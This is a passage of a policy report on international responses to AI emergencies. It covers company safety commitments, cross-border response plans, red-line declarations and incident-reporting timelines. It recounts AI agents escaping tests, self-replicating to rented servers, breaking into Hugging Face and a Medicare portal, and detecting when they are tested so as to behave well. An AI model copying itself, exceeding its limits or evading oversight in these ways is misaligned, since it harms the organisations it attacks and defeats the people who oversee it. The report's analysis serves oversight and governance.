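Companies can also limit which promises become law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how it meets the rules in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document mainly covers released models and some internal uses, whereas the Hugging Face agents escaped from a test.

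### Can company promises replace an agreement between states?

Company commitments are further along the scale of adoption than the US–China incident channel. OpenAI has a procedure for carrying out its commitment and has used it on a real model. It also told the public about Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. No reporting law in force would clearly have required this disclosure, because nobody had been hurt. Officials in Beijing and Washington could read the announcement at the same time, without needing a hotline.

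A company can also act faster than two governments because it controls its own servers and can settle the decision (*f*) and the action (*g*) in advance for anything that happens on them. If a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute one works as described, it will stop some runaway agents before any ministry learns of them.

However, the company controls only its own systems. It can't shut down a stolen copy of its model on servers in another country or order a rival to install the same safeguards. A foreign government also has little reason to depend on the promise. Chinese officials can't inspect the evidence that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, and American officials couldn't inspect Zhipu.ai's evidence if it made a similar claim. Each government would be trusting a company that can change its policy at short notice and whose own government may want it to beat foreign rivals.

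Company promises are therefore a useful supplement to an agreement between states but a poor substitute for one. They work best when the company still controls the dangerous system and stopping would delay it by only weeks, without letting competitors overtake it. In other cases, governments would have to require the same response from all leading developers and let outsiders check it. They would also need to decide what they will do themselves once a dangerous system has left the company's control.

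## Is there an agreed plan for what follows a warning?

As of early December 2026, no group of states appears to have adopted a joint response plan for AI emergencies or rehearsed one across a border. China has guidance for its own companies, and officials in Europe and the United States have run exercises with simulated crises, but each exercise involved only one country. The European officials found that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun. A 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents is a good model for requests for help. A mutual pause in AI development would be much harder to arrange, because neither side could yet be confident that the other had stopped.

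### What three governments would have to settle

Suppose the billing agent in the hospital case copied itself to rented servers in a third country before the engineer shut down the original. The hospitals' government has received a clear and accurate warning, but somebody still has to stop the copies, and the three governments have several things to decide.

| Question | Why it is difficult here | What a plan could say |
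|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the incident? | The company's logs and the hospitals' records each show half of it | Which technical body decides in each country, and how much proof it needs |
| Who may order a service or data centre to stop? | The servers' owner did nothing wrong and has other customers | Which authority gives the order, how fast, and who pays if it was a mistake |
| What evidence do they share? | Investigators want a copy of the agent, which may contain trade secrets | A list of facts to send at once and rules for protecting the rest |
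| Who helps the hospitals? | The people who know the agent best work for the company | Whom to ask, and who directs the helpers |
| When do the measures end? | Some officials will want to keep the servers offline just in case | An expiry date, unless the governments renew the measures |

The first three questions need answers before anyone can safely stop the copies. Imagine that each takes eight hours to negotiate and that the number of copies doubles every four hours. Both figures are invented. One copy at the time of the warning would become

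2^(24/4) = 64 copies

If the warning came an hour earlier, there would still be about 54, but there would be two if the governments had answered the questions in advance and needed only four hours to confirm the facts.

### What officials found when they tried it

Shamir and colleagues ran exercises in which German, Dutch and French officials had no agreed trigger for declaring a national crisis. They found that the officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Their government had funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure.

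Halfway through, the organisers introduced a second, equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it. The officials lost the leverage they had over the first developer. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, but had to discuss whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries. A plan would have to settle that question before the crisis, because an adversary may control the servers that need to go offline.

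*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four similar exercises at RAND in the United States. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide.

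The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was a runaway agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Doing both would be very difficult.

This is a serious problem for any joint plan that begins by establishing the cause, which may take days. The players found a partial solution in steps that make sense whoever is to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Two rival governments could agree to take such steps at home while they investigate.

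The players also wanted a back channel to China, set up before the crisis, and a way to shut down selected systems without shutting down everything. In one exercise they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications. An incident hotline could be compromised too, so it would need a backup that doesn't depend on the public internet.

These exercises are good evidence of which questions come up, but weak evidence that a plan would work. The designers chose an extreme scenario and gave the players no plan, so it isn't surprising that they asked for one. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials. Smith and colleagues intend to give future players ready-made plans to criticise, which would be a better test.

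The G7 group of wealthy democracies may go further and hold cross-border exercises on AI risks in finance. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October that the group intends to do so, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials had set no date, and this comes from a single report in a minor outlet. Such exercises could test cooperation between allies, but China is not a G7 member.

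AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also worked through scenarios in which a runaway AI damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies, according to Axios reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. Their planning includes how to educate Congress after a major incident. This preparation is sensible, but companies can't learn from it whether a foreign ministry will cooperate.

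### Can a government order a shutdown?

An international plan is of little use if the governments that sign it can't carry out their part. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported in September 2025 that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted by Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. If the copies of the billing agent were on British servers, ministers might have to ask the owner to switch them off, and the owner could refuse.

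The players in the American exercises thought their own government would also struggle to shut down large numbers of connected machines. It would need help from the companies that build and run them, some of which are abroad.

Besides legal powers, officials would need to know where copies of the AI system are. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources and that developers practise passing incidents up to senior decision-makers. They add that firewalls and malware detection, though essential, may not contain an advanced AI system. A government could therefore lawfully close a data centre that holds one copy and still miss another elsewhere.

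### China's four phases

China has made more progress on domestic planning. Its emergency law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases. In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, applied the same phases to generative AI in guidance that also sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose measures for each phase. An earlier version of their paper appeared in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They define a catastrophe as an exceptionally destructive event with lasting effects on many people over a wide area. In practice, this means at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top level of China's plan for natural disasters.

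| Phase | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities; share threat information between companies; set up lines between developers and authorities; agree on standard tests |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests; have authorities and computing providers look for runaway copies |
| Response and rescue | Fix the flaw; restrict access to the model, including inside the company; report to regulators or the public |
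| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blame; update safety policies; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

In the hospital case, the monitoring phase would help most. Computing providers looking for runaway copies might find the agent on the rented servers before anyone had to negotiate. The providers could then cut off its access to hardware, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

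But most of the paper is about prevention, which Zhang and colleagues compare to fire-resistant building codes as opposed to fire escapes. They mainly recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to keep if-then safety policies and to test for catastrophic risks before release. They acknowledge that such policies mainly serve the first two phases and may miss unforeseen threats. They also report that none of the three Chinese companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework has done so, which supports their case for a legal requirement.

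Chinese authorities had a small real test in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments in China. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down if it misbehaved.

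This was a quick response to the kind of mistake the billing agent makes. However, the authorities were dealing with a known program inside their own country and could give orders to the organisations using it. The measures Zhang and colleagues list are also domestic, so they don't settle what Chinese officials should do if the program is running on foreign servers.

### The proposal from Venice

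In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed an international response at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between leading researchers. Gillian Hadfield, a participant, asked what would happen if someone detected models starting to improve themselves. "Who are you going to call?" she said, Tobin reported in The New York Times.

The group called on states to agree on technical and institutional preparations for advanced AI, whenever it arrives. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the group also wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and eventually help audit their rules. The agreements would commit these authorities to measures such as registering models and disclosing information about them, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic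 Risks* (2024).

Registration would help answer the first question in the hospital case, because officials could look up who developed the model behind the agent. The proposal doesn't settle who may order a shutdown or when one must end. That omission is reasonable in a short statement by scientists, but diplomats would still have to negotiate most of the plan.

The proposal gives little detail, but its supporters make it more important. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Their support shows that prominent people in China and the West can agree that a plan is needed. Two years later, governments have not created the body, so the proposal is still rated *proposed* on the scale of adoption.

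Serious progress may have to wait for a crisis, so Chatham House recommends writing "off-the-shelf" agreements now, as governments have done in arms control and finance. Leaders could then start from a finished text when a crisis comes.

Drafting an agreement in advance would take few resources and is probably worth trying, but an unsigned draft doesn't give anyone the power to close a data centre. The draft would be more useful if governments also passed the domestic laws it depends on and had officials rehearse it.

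### Asking for help

The treaty on nuclear assistance and the convention on early warning both date from September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. Under the assistance treaty, a state that needs help after a nuclear accident may ask any other party, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, even if the accident happened in another country. It says what kind of help it needs, and the other state must promptly say whether it can provide it, but is not obliged to help.

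The convention also settles several matters that would otherwise cause arguments on the night:

- States tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could offer.
- The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory.
- Help may be free. If it isn't, the state that asked pays the costs.
- The state that asked generally protects the helpers from legal claims.
- Either side can end the assistance after consulting the other and giving written notice.

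States have used the convention several times, mostly after accidents with medical or industrial radiation sources. An AI version could work much the same way. The hospitals' government would send a request on a standard form, and the company's government would reply within, say, two hours. The form could ask for the times and addresses the agent used, a tool to detect copies of it, and an engineer to answer questions by phone.

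The nuclear comparison is weakest on who would provide the help. Governments employ many nuclear specialists, but the people who understand a particular AI agent usually work for its developer. A government that promised help would therefore need contracts with developers or a law that lets it call on their engineers. Zhang and colleagues suggest vetting outside experts in advance, which would also help a country without a large AI industry.

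Trust would be a problem too. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to give American engineers access to a hospital's network during a suspected cyberattack, and American officials would be just as reluctant to let Chinese engineers in. The helpers could stay out of the network and send tools and instructions for local technicians to check and use. This would take longer, but a worried government would be much more likely to accept it.

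Even a perfect request for help would not be enough to get the rented servers isolated, because the third country hosting them might have suffered no harm. That country would need a separate duty to act when victims elsewhere ask. It could isolate the suspected servers for 24 hours after a properly documented request, then release them unless investigators have found something. This would stop the agent from spreading while the governments talked, and the owner would lose at most a day's business.

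### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Some people want states to be able to slow AI development itself, not just stop a single agent. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief research officer, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The signatories worried about AI that automates AI research. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve security, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

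The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not ask anyone to pause. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. That wording probably helped it attract so many signatures, but the signatories may therefore disagree about when to use the tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

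A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026. In a reciprocal pause, each of two states stops certain work on condition that the other does too.

### Why each side needs evidence

In a "prisoner's dilemma", the term in the Axios headline, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Suppose two countries agree to a 12-month pause, and each month is scored with the following invented numbers.

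| What happens | Your score per month |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 |
| Both continue | 1 |
| You continue while the other pauses | 4 |
| You pause while the other continues | 0 |

If both countries keep the agreement, each scores 36 over the year. If one cheats for *d* months until the other finds out and resumes work, the cheater scores

4*d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 + 3*d*

This is more than 36 only if *d* is more than eight, so cheating is attractive only when it goes unnoticed for more than eight months. A lead in AI might be worth much more than these scores suggest, in which case the other side would have to discover the cheating much sooner.

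Governments can observe some of what they would need to know. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors could count chips and read power meters. But a busy data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Automated research is even harder to spot, because it can consist largely of running existing models.

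Suppose inspectors visit a random tenth of the other country's data centres each month, and the country cheats at one of them. If the inspectors always recognise forbidden work, the cheating lasts 7.2 months on average during the year, and the country does slightly better by keeping the agreement. If they recognise it only half the time, the average rises to 9.2 months and it does better by cheating. Secret data centres would further reduce the chance of detection.

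Inspectors could recognise more if they examined the software and its records, but they would also see trade secrets and possibly military secrets. Researchers would have to find ways to prove what a chip has been used for without revealing everything else. The Venice scientists called for research on independent verification in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), and the July letter says the world still lacks the tools it needs. Current proposals could therefore support a limit on very large, visible projects better than a complete stop.

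There is also a good argument against pausing everything in an emergency. In all four American exercises, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI because they thought they would need it to defend networks against AI attacks. A pause that stopped this work could leave hospitals more exposed to such attacks. But an exception for defence would be easy to abuse, since the same model can find flaws to repair or to exploit.

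Two governments could agree to suspend the use of one dangerous type of agent for 72 hours, with exceptions listed in advance. Neither could gain much by cheating for three days, so they would need less evidence of compliance than for a year-long halt. They would still need to check that the agents had stopped, because one side might mistakenly believe it had shut them all down.

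## What have red-line declarations changed?

A pause needs a starting signal, which could be the crossing of a red line that governments have already agreed on. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines in March 2024, and a larger campaign asked governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not done so, although dozens had endorsed more general statements. The EU has binding prohibitions with large fines, but these cover practices such as social scoring, not runaway agents.

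### Use, behaviour and capability

A red line on use prohibits people from using AI in certain ways, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi addressed in Lima. A red line on behaviour prohibits certain actions by the system itself, such as copying itself without approval, whatever its owner wanted. Since courts cannot fine a model, a red line on behaviour only becomes law as a duty on the people who build or run the system.

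A capability threshold is a level of ability at which someone has to act, usually by adding safeguards, after which the work may continue. If OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks had been a red line, for example, the company could not have released its model Astra even with safeguards.

Red lines on uses, behaviours and capabilities also need different evidence. Investigators who suspect a forbidden use have to find out what people decided, while forbidden behaviour should show up in the system's logs. Testers can check for a capability before anything has gone wrong, which helps with early warning, but a capable system may never misbehave.

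### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series that later produced the Venice proposal, met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and British government officials. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines:

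- **Replication or improvement:** An AI system must not be able to duplicate or upgrade itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power-seeking:** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
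- **Cyberattacks:** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of the five red lines forbid a system from being *able* to do something, so they limit capability and are very strict if read literally. For example, after Astra's results in OpenAI's hacking tests, it would be hard to argue that the model is unable to carry out a damaging attack. OpenAI could reply that its safeguards prevent the released version from doing so, but the statement doesn't make clear whether that is enough.

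The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register large models and training runs, and a country would have to pass an international audit of its rules to access global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines, through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. This requirement is probably the most demanding part of the statement, because a developer that couldn't tell whether its model was safe would have to hold it back.

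### The campaign for an agreement by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It had more than 200 prominent supporters at its launch, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*, and later more than 300, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security. More than 90 organisations also support it, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

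They want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In the French version, they ask for a *political* agreement, which would be much easier to reach in time because parliaments wouldn't have to ratify it.

The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, but it gives examples.

| Suggested lines on use | Suggested lines on behaviour |
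|---|---|
| Letting AI make nuclear launch decisions | Uncontrolled release of agents that can attack critical infrastructure |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation |
| AI that poses as a human | Systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them |
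| Sexual abuse images of children, and hidden manipulation of minors | |
| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | |

The campaign's organisers report that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of concern, including weapons of mass destruction and children's safety. This is encouraging, but people who agree that cyberattacks are a problem may still disagree about which ones to ban.

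### What happened to the Seoul thresholds?

Ten weeks after the scientists met, governments had described a risk close to one of the Beijing red lines. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. It describes two model abilities that could pose severe risks: giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

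The wording is similar to Beijing's, but the ministers did not prohibit anything. They planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

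The French summit's declaration in February 2025 contained no thresholds. China signed it, but the United States refused, and so did Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). More countries joined partly because the summits required less of them. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) notes that by the New Delhi meeting, the summits had turned from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits.

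### How governments responded to the campaign

The Global Call published a timetable for reaching an agreement, which makes it easy to check progress.

| What the campaign hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2026: states endorse the first red lines in New Delhi | A declaration without concrete commitments |
| July 2026: a UN dialogue in Geneva publishes a list of clear, verifiable lines | The dialogue took place, but no such list appears to have come out of it |
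| End of 2026: a UN resolution invites negotiations, or a group of ministers starts them | Neither appears to have happened by early December |

The UN will hold its next dialogue in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

Governments came closest with a statement that Norway and Finland organised in September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, and did not include the United States or China. By November, 32 countries had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

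The leaders mention that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but they don't describe this as crossing a red line. They ask for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

If the proposed institution had existed in August, governments could have met within days of OpenAI's announcement about Astra to discuss the same evidence. Before they could use it in an emergency, governments would have to finish exploring the idea, create the institution and agree on its thresholds.

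The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants the framework within a year, with independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* points out that this is a political appeal and that there is no evidence the US or China has committed to it.

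Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants an off switch to be a condition of buying an AI system, so that her government can stop whatever it has bought. A small country could put this in its contracts without waiting for a treaty. The condition wouldn't help against an agent that a foreign company runs on foreign servers.

Talks on autonomous weapons show that countries can be slow to agree on a red line on use even when most of them want one. In November, a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an AP report published by WFTV. Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a ban.

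### The EU's prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and reading employees' emotions at work. The last of these is allowed for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion, whereas New York's maximum for a first failure to report an incident is $1 million.

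The Global Call cites the EU's bans as proof that red lines on AI already exist. The bans do show that a government can write red lines into law and attach penalties. However, they restrict how AI is used, and none prohibits a system from copying itself or escaping its operators' control. The AI Act also excludes military and national security uses. The billing agent that deletes hospital files would probably not violate Article 5, even if it put lives at risk.

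The European Commission needed well over 100 pages of guidelines to explain these few prohibitions. A short international declaration would need similar guidelines before an official could apply it in an overnight emergency.

### Turning one red line into a test

The red line on self-replication is a good candidate for a test because people can look for copies. The test below and its numbers are invented.

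Testers put an AI agent on a closed network that imitates the internet. The network has servers for rent, an account with some money in it, and a file containing the agent's weights. They give the agent an ordinary billing job and mention that they will shut down its server in an hour. They say nothing about copying. An hour later, they shut down the server and check whether any part of the agent is still running elsewhere.

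| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as a crossing? | A working copy on an unapproved machine, without a named person's written approval |
| Who checks? | A government testing institute, while another country's institute repeats some of the runs |
| How much error is acceptable? | At most a 5% chance of missing an agent that copies itself in 1% of runs |
| What follows? | The developer isolates the model, tells its government within 24 hours and doesn't release the model until it passes a new test |

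If an agent copies itself in one run out of 100, the chance that 100 runs all look clean is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%, which meets the rule. But an agent that copies itself once in 10,000 runs would pass the same test 97% of the time. If customers then gave it a million jobs, it would make about 100 copies. The Beijing statement would require the developer to prove that its model won't cross the line. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

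More runs don't help if the agent can detect that it is being tested. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva dialogue that frontier models can do this. A model might therefore behave well for three million runs and then copy itself in a real company. Tests can give strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but only rather weak evidence that it is safe.

The test could also raise false alarms. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when many customers are using it, and nobody approves each copy separately, so the rule would need to allow approval in advance for a set number of copies on named machines. The Beijing wording requires human approval *and assistance*, so an agent that copied itself with an engineer's approval but without help would still cross the line, which the scientists probably didn't intend.

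The hospital case is harder still because the billing company probably rents its model, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. When the agent "copies itself", it moves its instructions, passwords and memory to another machine and keeps calling the same model from there. If the rule defined a copy by its weights, the agent would not have crossed the red line. The hospitals would notice no difference if the agent had stolen the weights instead, but the developer could no longer disable every copy at once by blocking the account they use.

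### Are red lines too vague?

Critics fairly object that several of the red lines are vaguely worded. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether an agent that opens a bank account has "unduly" increased its power. In an emergency, they might spend as long debating what the line means as they would have spent debating the incident without it.

Supporters usually reply that even an imperfect prohibition leaves governments less to argue about. After an incident, two governments have to work out what happened and whether it was serious enough to act on. If both have declared that no agent may copy itself without approval, they have already answered the second question. An official who discovers an unapproved copy can call a minister without first having to prove that it matters.

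The history of chemical weapons partly supports this. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Governments didn't need to discuss whether sarin was acceptable, because a treaty had long banned it. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later. But international investigators took until late October to conclude that the Syrian government was responsible, and Russia rejected their finding. The ban made it easier for a government that trusted its own evidence to react quickly, but it couldn't make others accept that evidence.

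An AI red line would probably work the same way. It would help most when both sides can see the evidence, for instance when technicians in two countries find copies of the same agent, and much less when one side has only the other's word. The critics are right that "power-seeking" is too vague, but they are too pessimistic about "replication", which a few pages of definitions could make workable.

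### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In the same speech, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In September, his adviser Michael Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that governments should develop their own expertise and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

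China says it wants global rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025 that could set rules, and that Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also quotes an earlier Chinese ambassador, who warned in 2023 against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international controls on AI, chose encouraging statements, so the ones it quotes are a poor guide to what China would sign.

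China's record is less encouraging. It stayed out of the Seoul agreement on thresholds. In February 2026, China and the United States declined to endorse non-binding principles on military AI that 35 countries supported, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*. China may dislike texts it had little part in writing. It may also find it easy to support global rules in general while the United States is certain to block them. A proposal for one specific prohibition, with outside testing of Chinese models, would show how serious China is.

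A joint US–China red line therefore looks more realistic than a UN treaty. Trump objects to global regulation, but he has already agreed to an incident channel with China. The self-replication line would be a natural place to start, since the United States accepted similar wording in Seoul as a description of a severe risk, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister signed the Beijing version.

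## How much time would each arrangement save?

The time an arrangement saves depends on which stage is slow. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell Australia. A duty to report within 72 hours would have removed 26 of those 29 days, and a hotline would have saved about a day and a half. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. A 72-hour deadline is useless in a false nuclear alarm, where it matters much more whether an officer may call the other side without waiting for permission.

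### Two companies, one break-in

The attack on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, is unusually well documented because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published their dates. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and those for Hugging Face's side come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
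| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and switch the service off |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
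| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. Its staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier, including the June alert two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handle incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Engineers can therefore have the evidence for weeks before anyone with authority understands it, and a reporting deadline usually starts to run only then.

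The 17 July entry is the most useful for judging hotlines. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact that day, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies established within a day that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Comparing technical details on 17 July would have saved three days if Hugging Face already had the server name, and no time otherwise.

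OpenAI's first public account, published on 21 July, was incomplete. On 29 July, the company added that it was examining the effects on other outside parties (OpenAI, 2026). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) notes that the company had found more affected organisations than it first reported. Hugging Face still benefited from hearing on 20 July because it could stop looking for an unknown attacker.

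Records of other 2026 incidents are less complete. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations in incidents going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, so the public learned of the earliest one 91 to 120 days after it happened. In September, Google confirmed breaches dating from May, 93 to 152 days earlier. These figures include both the time taken to discover the incidents and the time taken to report them, and the companies may have told the victims before they told the public.

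Someone other than the developer can also discover an incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. The tester then has to tell the developer before the developer can warn anyone, which adds a step that most reporting rules don't account for.

Sometimes a deadline exists but outsiders can't tell whether the company met it. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Fortune (2026) found that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived, so the EU's deadlines of two and 15 days may have saved weeks in this case or no time at all.

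### The Medicare portal, stage by stage

The Australian case is the best-documented example of what happens after a warning arrives. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranged them into a timeline.

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the break-in from OpenAI nearly three months later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

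All dates below are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Stage | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery (*a*) | The agent gets in early on 19 June; OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by 12 August | 54 days |
| The company's report (*b*) | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September | 29 days |
| Contact (*d*) | Staff open the email at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September | 35.5 hours |
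| Checking and action (*e*, *g*) | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September | 4.2 days |

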